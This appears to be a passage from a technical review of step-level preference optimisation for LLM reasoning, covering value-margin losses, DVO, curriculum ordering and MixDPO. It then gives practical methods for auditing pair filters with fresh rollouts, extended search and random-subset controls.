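$V_w$ and $V_l$ are the values of the chosen and rejected steps, and $\gamma$ sets how much the gap between them matters. The form is similar to ELMER's. The loss falls to standard DPO's starting value only when the policy's separation $\beta h$ reaches $\gamma$ times the gap.

SPPD takes its values from a verifier's scores rather than rollout averages. It keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5, to limit the effect of scoring noise. One published pair comes from a problem that asks for the value of $64^2 - 36^2$. The chosen step, which correctly gives the two factors as 100 and 28, scores 0.934. The rejected step, which multiplies them and gets 1,400 instead of 2,800, scores 0.258.

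Yi and colleagues compared the varying margin with a fixed one and with none. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Margin | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Varies with the gap | 71.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.6 | 89.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Varies with the gap | 51.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Fixed | 49.2 | 83.5 |
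| Llama3.1-8B | None | 48.8 | 83.2 |

The order is the same in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the varying margin beats the fixed one by about five problems for Qwen and ten for Llama. The results also provide little evidence about close pairs, because the filter had already removed them. With rollout averages, a varying margin would magnify the error when a gap is wide only by chance, as ELMER's loss does.

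Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, do without pairs. Their method, DVO, fits the policy to the search values with a squared error:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\beta\log\rho(a) - \big[V(s') + r - V(s)\big]\Big)^2.$$

$V(s)$ is the value before the step, $V(s')$ is the value after it, and $r$ is any reward earned at the step. A step that raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6 has a target of 0.1, which with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it 2.7 times as likely as before. The targets of two siblings with no immediate reward differ by the gap between their values, the same separation that Putta and colleagues' theorem gives. Siblings with close values therefore get close targets, and the pipeline does not need to label one as better.

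DVO searched with up to 80 iterations per problem and took four successful and four failed examples from each tree. Three rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K and from 22.5% to 26.5% on MATH. DPO on sibling steps reached 76.6% and 23.3%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, DVO reached 90.7% and 40.3%, compared with 87.7% and 36.7%.

Fitting values still requires the values to be accurate. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.18, which is typical for eight rollouts at a success rate of 0.5, changes the target probability by a factor of about six. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues reduced the number of search iterations, accuracy dropped noticeably, and more than 40 iterations generally gave better results. They found that GSM8K needed more precise values than the harder MATH problems, and suggest that easy problems require finer distinctions between steps.

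A third use of the gap is to decide when the model trains on each pair. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaLLM-CPL, which first removes pairs with a value gap of 1 or less on its own scale. It then rescales the reward gap and the gap in log-probability under the current policy, and ranks the remaining pairs by the first plus half the second. Training starts with the highest-ranked pair from every problem, then moves to the second-highest, so that no single problem dominates the early updates. The method updates the ranking before each pass through the data.

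| Model and test | Shuffled, first pass | Ordered, first pass | Shuffled, second pass | Ordered, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 32.4 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 54.8 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.2 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 33.1 |

A second pass over the pairs lowered accuracy when they were shuffled but raised it when they were ordered. Each figure comes from the best of several saved checkpoints, so the results may be too high for all the methods. Ordering doesn't change the labels, so it can't correct a mislabeled pair. It moves pairs with narrow gaps later in training, but a mislabeled pair whose gap is wide by chance moves earlier. AlphaLLM-CPL takes its gaps from trained models, so a pipeline that ranks pairs by a few rollouts would put more mislabeled pairs early by chance.

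### Imitating the chosen option

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO is especially likely to lower the probability of both responses in a pair when they are similar. The paper's method, MixDPO, uses supervised fine-tuning on close pairs, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

MixDPO sorts pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then fine-tunes on the chosen responses from the rest. UltraFeedback contains about 61,000 pairs rated by a language model, and 7,387 of them had gaps below 0.5. The table compares MixDPO with standard DPO on three benchmarks judged by a language model. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10, and the other columns are win rates.

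| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

MixDPO did better than DPO except on Arena-Hard with LLaMA-3-8B, where it scored 3.8 points lower. Some of the improvement comes from sorting the pairs. To isolate the effect of the last stage, Pang and colleagues kept the same sorted DPO training and then discarded the close pairs, continued DPO on them, or trained the model to imitate their chosen responses. Imitation gave a notably higher length-adjusted win rate than discarding the close pairs.

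The benefit over standard DPO, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.37%, disappeared when imitation replaced DPO on more of the data. With a threshold of 1, 18,653 pairs went to imitation and the win rate fell from 14.42% to 6.48%. With a threshold of 1.5, 30,653 pairs went to imitation and the win rate fell to 3.80%, about the same as before preference training.

These gaps are differences between a judge's ratings of whole responses, so the threshold of 0.5 has no direct equivalent in a search tree. Imitation has one clear advantage for noisy search pairs: ranking the two steps wrongly does little harm when both are good. For steps with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, choosing the higher-scoring one after eight rollouts each, and skipping ties, gives an average success rate of 0.57. Choosing at random gives 0.55, so imitation gains little from the comparison. When both steps are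 poor, however, imitation makes a poor step more likely. A minimum value for the chosen step, like the one in STAIR, would exclude these pairs.

### Choosing among these options

More search makes sense when rollouts take little compute and a few decisions matter a great deal, such as a choice near the start of a task that the agent will face often. If the search has tried only two or three next steps under each sibling, it should sample new ones before repeating the old ones. If it picks branches by their scores, it may also need a correction like SIPO's.

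When the budget is fixed, the easiest way to keep close pairs is to give them soft labels. How much to soften a label depends on why the pair is close. After a short search, the main concern is that the label may be wrong, so $\alpha$ should reflect the probability of an error, which depends on both the results and the number of rollouts. After a long search, the order may be clear even though the difference is small, and $\sigma(\text{gap})$ can then serve as a label that reflects the size of the difference. Visit counts alone are a poor substitute for $\alpha$ or $\sigma(\text{gap})$, but a threshold scaled to them can identify the pairs that need softening.

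Fitting values works well when every step has a reasonably precise score and the goal is to learn from small differences. It is a poor choice deep in a tree, where many scores rest on one or two rollouts. A margin that varies with the gap is safest when the scores come from a reliable verifier and a filter has already removed the doubtful pairs. Ordering the pairs takes little extra work and can be combined with any of these losses, but the labels need to be reliable first.

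Imitation is suited to close pairs in which both steps usually succeed. Pang and colleagues got their best results using it on a small share of the data, about an eighth. If both steps usually fail and the search can't run more rollouts, discarding the pair is still sensible, because there is little to imitate and no reliable order to learn.

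## Testing a filter before relying on it

Anyone who drops close pairs or softens their labels assumes that new rollouts would give the same labels, that the search found the continuations that matter, and that the remaining pairs still represent the task. The finished trees can't confirm these assumptions, but an audit of a few hundred pairs can check them before a full training run. The audit should start with the labels, because the other tests mean little if most of the labels are due to chance.

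### Fresh rollouts for kept and discarded pairs

The builder draws a random sample of pairs from each band of measured gap, including the bands the filter discards. The policy then runs equal numbers of new rollouts from the two steps of each pair, with the same weights, sampling settings and scoring program as before. The fresh gap is the chosen step's new success rate minus the rejected step's. If it is negative, the rejected step did better in the new rollouts, which contradicts the label.

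The original rollouts can't be used to test the filter. They determined the labels, so recounting them would show no reversals. They also exaggerate the score gap, since the filter kept many pairs because chance had widened their gaps.

Steps X and Y, with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, show how large the exaggeration can be. With eight rollouts each and a threshold of 0.375, about 80% of the kept pairs favour X and 20% favour Y. The average fresh gap in favour of the chosen step should therefore be

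$$0.8\times 0.1 - 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.06,$$

although the measured gaps of the same pairs average 0.45. Pooling the eight old rollouts with eight new ones would still give about 0.25.

| Measured gap | Share of all X and Y pairs | True order errors | Expected fresh gap | Reversals counted with eight fresh rollouts each, ties skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 33% | 40% | 0.02 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 31% | 0.04 | 43% |
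| 0.375 | 15% | 23% | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.07 | 37% |
| 0.625 or more | 3% | 11% | 0.08 | 35% |
| **All kept pairs** | **24%** | **20%** | **0.06** | **39%** |

The last column overstates how many pairs are in the wrong order, because it counts reversals from a small number of fresh rollouts. The new results are as noisy as the old ones, so even a set with no order errors would show 31% reversals here. With 128 fresh rollouts per step, the count for the kept pairs falls to about 22%, close to the true 20%. The average fresh gap is unbiased however few rollouts each step gets. A sample of 400 kept pairs with eight fresh rollouts per step takes 6,400 rollouts and estimates this average to within about 0.026, at two standard errors. Reversal counts are still useful for comparing bands if every band gets the same number of fresh rollouts.

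*VinePPO* (2024), which trains models by reinforcement learning with values estimated from fresh rollouts, uses a more precise reference. It treats the average of 256 rollouts as the true value of a step, then tests whether other estimates can pick the best of five possible next steps. At a success rate of 0.5, this average has a standard error of 0.03, so it would order X and Y correctly about 99% of the time. Scoring all five steps this way takes 1,280 rollouts per context, which is feasible for a few dozen contexts.

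The same paper also shows why an audit should report results by success rate. A good overall figure can hide poor estimates for steps with mid-range success rates, where siblings are hardest to rank. The paper's estimates, from nine rollouts by default, fell within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time. For a step with a true success rate between 0.3 and 0.7, an estimate from nine rollouts can be that close at most 27% of the time, so most of the accurate estimates must have come from steps that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

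Experiments on a related problem have measured how much reusing data to choose between options inflates the winner's score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small set of test items. When the loop reused the same 16 items throughout, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In four runs on one task that started from a competent instruction, scores in loops with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, while accuracy on unused items fell by an average of 2.2 points.

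Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Using fresh data to decide which versions to accept did not help. Loops that chose a version on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below loops that kept the best score, though that difference could be chance. Hu and Tang studied instructions rather than search trees, and their scoring was deterministic. They expect random rollouts to make the overstatement larger.

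Their model also gives a way to predict the fresh gap from scores that the builder already has. If the true success rates of siblings have variance $s^2$ and the rollouts add independent error with variance $e^2$, the share of a sibling's lead over the siblings' average that should survive is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

Subtracting $e^2$ from the variance of the measured scores, averaged over many trees, gives an estimate of $s^2$. Suppose true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so $s^2 = 0.01$, and each step gets eight rollouts at rates near 0.5, so $e^2 = 0.031$. About 24% of a measured gap should remain in fresh rollouts, so a gap of 0.5 between the best and worst siblings should shrink to about 0.12. If the fresh gap is much smaller than predicted, the scores contain more error than the formula accounts for, perhaps because the original rollouts shared later steps.

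Both steps of each pair need fresh rollouts, even though rerunning only one would save compute. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes a case where reusing old results is safe. A developer has picked the best-scoring model and wants to know whether an update improves on it. Reusing the old model's results lets 256 new evaluations supply 256 comparisons instead of 128. The old model's score is probably too high, which makes the update look worse than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. In a preference pair, however, the chosen step's score is likely to be too high, so reusing it would favour the label under test.

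Running two separate batches from the same step can test the audit procedure. The average difference between them should be zero, much as it was for two fresh siblings in the comparison by Fu and colleagues.

### Continuing the search

Fresh rollouts can show that two steps are about equally good for the current policy, but not whether a longer search would separate them. Steps D and E look nearly alike in fresh rollouts, although the search average for D rose to 0.75 once the search found the better next step after D. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls rollout labels highly sensitive to the policy that does the sampling. More rollouts from the same policy repeat its tendencies.

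To test a filter, the builder takes a random sample of trees, raises the search budget perhaps tenfold, and records each pair's gap at several points during the search. The search has to keep sampling new next steps, because revisiting the old ones only makes the existing estimates more precise and doesn't show how new steps would change the gaps. The sample should include trees whose pairs passed the filter, since some wide gaps will close.

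A pair can separate without a real difference between its members. In the example, one in ten of the policy's samples after D is the better next step. The table shows how often a search finds that step, and how often it would find such a step under only one of two siblings when both have one.

| Next steps sampled under each sibling | Finds D's better next step | Finds one under only one of two equal siblings |
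|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 22 | 90% | 18% |
| 44 | 99% | 2% |

Extending the tree from three next steps to ten slightly increases the number of false separations. Discarding the tree and searching again from both siblings with new random samples fixes this. With 22 next steps under each, D should lead E clearly in about nine repeats out of ten. Two equal siblings would separate in fewer than two repeats out of ten, and each would lead about equally often.

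At five rollouts per next step, one such repeat takes 220 rollouts per pair, so this test suits dozens of trees rather than thousands. Its most useful result is the share of close pairs that separate reliably. If that share is high, the filter is discarding pairs that a wider search could separate, and the builder should widen the search before adjusting the threshold. Pairs that stay close may still differ in ways this policy could not find. Continuing some of the trees with a stronger model would show whether the steps are equally good or the policy was too weak to separate them.

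### A random subset of the same size

A filter changes both the number of pairs and their quality, so He and colleagues' threshold tests on Tree-PLV could not explain why accuracy fell at a threshold of 0.5. The control is a model trained on the same number of pairs as the filtered set, drawn at random from the unfiltered pairs, excluding ties. It should get as many training updates as the model trained on the filtered set.

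*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* includes this comparison for DPO, with five training runs per setting. The filter removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margin, and the control removed a random 10%. The table shows the percentage of clean held-out pairs each model ranked correctly, and its score on Precise IF, which tests how well a model ranks responses by how exactly they follow instructions.

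| Corrupted training pairs | Held-out pairs, random removal | Held-out pairs, margin filter | Precise IF, random removal | Precise IF, margin filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.21 | 56.47 | 48.13 | 46.13 |
| 20% | 50.15 | 54.43 | 50.25 | 44.50 |
| 40% | 43.32 | 48.57 | 56.00 | 50.50 |

Removing the same number of pairs at random had almost no effect on the held-out results, so the choice of pairs mattered there. But the filtered models scored lower on Precise IF in all three conditions. They also scored lower than the random control on two other instruction-following tests in every condition, though often by less than the variation between runs. Testing only on held-out pairs from the same dataset would have made the filter look successful.

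The size of the benefit may not carry over to search trees. The filter used the policy's own margin instead of a search gap, and the corrupted pairs contained responses to other prompts with the labels reversed. Such pairs are probably easier to detect than two sibling steps ranked in the wrong order.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, a filter for reliable labels did worse than random selection. The paper trained verifiers on quarters of a dataset of 565,000 solutions, in which each step's label came from 16 rollouts. The quarter whose positive steps had the highest success rates gave an F1 score of 62.75 on human-labelled steps, compared with 63.37 for a random quarter and 65.12 for the full set. A quarter chosen for both reliable labels and a mixture of right and wrong steps within each solution scored 65.46.

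More surprisingly, the quarter with the lowest average success rates, where many labels were doubtful, also beat the random quarter, scoring 64.18. In that quarter, 12.6% of the steps were labeled "wrong", compared with 3.6% in the random one, so the verifier was trained on many more errors. A filtered set can therefore beat the control because it contains a more useful mix of examples, even if its labels are worse.

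The builder should compare the filtered set with the full range of results from several random subsets, because one subset is not enough for a fair control. With a second model, the paper's random 10% subset scored 61.99 and its random 15% subset scored 59.82, so the choice of random data changed the result more than many filters do. The pairs from the fresh-rollout test make a good test set for all of these models, as long as the trees they came from supply no training data. The builder should report accuracy separately for pairs with wide and narrow score gaps in the fresh rollouts.

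### What the filter removes

The remaining check needs no new rollouts. The builder groups pairs by task type, tree depth and visit count, counts each group before and after filtering, and looks for groups whose share of the pairs has changed sharply.

Visit counts are worth checking because a filter can change their mix through noise alone. Suppose every step in a dataset has a true success rate of 0.5, so no pair contains a real difference. In 80% of the pairs both steps have eight visits, and in the other 20% both have two. A threshold of 0.375 passes 21% of the eight-visit pairs and 63% of the two-visit pairs, so two-visit pairs grow from 20% of the data to 43%.

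Estimation error can rise or fall with depth. *VinePPO* found that when every step got the same number of rollouts, errors in its estimates shrank towards the end of a solution because the model's continuations became more predictable. An ordinary search gives deep steps fewer visits, which raises the error. Finding out which effect is larger in a particular tree requires grouping the fresh gaps by depth and visit count.

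A June 2026 study of tool-calling agents, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, shows how unevenly a check can remove pairs across tasks. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, handled simulated customer-service requests. The study matched successful and failed attempts at the same task and paired the two actions at the point where the attempts diverged. It then checked the pairs against the benchmark's annotations of correct actions, removing a pair if the successful attempt had made an error before that point or if the rejected action was correct.

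This check compared candidate pairs with annotations and set no minimum gap. The share of pairs it removed ranged from 12% in banking tasks to 57% in retail tasks. Since each pair came from one success and one failure, a filter on the outcomes of the two attempts would have measured a wide gap in every pair, including the unsuitable ones. Even a small sample of annotations can expose errors that no number of rollouts from the same policy would reveal.

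The counts should start before the filter, because some failures never become pairs. In telecom, about half of the attempts used all 50 steps gathering information and never took an action. No pairs could teach the agent to stop searching, and training on the final 161 pairs left telecom results almost unchanged. Rewards rose from 0.667 to 0.713 in airline tasks and from 0.289 to 0.319 in retail, the two areas where the check had removed the most. The study attributes these gains to the check and a change to the training prompt, but does not separate their effects.

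Three of the study's 16 training runs show how misleading the margin can be. The chosen reward in the table is the log-probability of the correct actions after training minus their log-probability before.

| Training run | Margin | Pairs ranked as labelled | Chosen reward | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates | 2.83 | 93% | +0.03 | Best overall reward |
| 150 updates | 3.93 | 91% | −0.28 | Banking reward fell to 0.01 |
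| 150 updates, higher learning rate, weaker drift penalty | 5.05 | 94% | −1.16 | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The run with the widest margin and the highest ranking accuracy had a chosen reward of −1.16, which means that the model gave correct actions only about 31% of their earlier probability. These results come from one model and one baseline run, without error bars, and the agent trained and tested on the same tasks. Still, logging the chosen reward takes almost no effort, and the margin can't replace it.

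### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept pairs have a fresh gap far below the measured one | Too few rollouts, or selection of the best and worst siblings | Run more rollouts per step and repeat the fresh-rollout test |
| The fresh gap is also well below the variance formula's prediction | Original rollouts shared later steps, or visits were very uneven | Group fresh gaps by visit count and by number of next steps tried |
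| Discarded pairs have nearly the same fresh gap as kept pairs | The measured gap carries little information, or the threshold is too strict | Compare the filtered set with soft labels on all pairs |
| Many close pairs separate when the search continues | The search stopped before finding important continuations | Search again from both siblings with new samples |
| The leading sibling changes from one repeat to the next | Luck in finding a rare good continuation | Sample more next steps under each sibling |
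| The filtered set does no better than random subsets of equal size | The filter adds little, or loses useful comparisons | Try a lower threshold and test close pairs separately |
| The filtered set wins on held-out pairs but loses on other benchmarks | The model has learned preferences specific to the dataset | Test on new tasks and compare results by task type |
| One task, depth or visit count gains or loses a large share | Uneven noise, or true gaps of different sizes | Measure fresh gaps within that group, then match the random subset to the same mix |
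| The margin rises while the chosen reward turns negative | Training is suppressing correct steps along with wrong ones | Test an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate on complete tasks |
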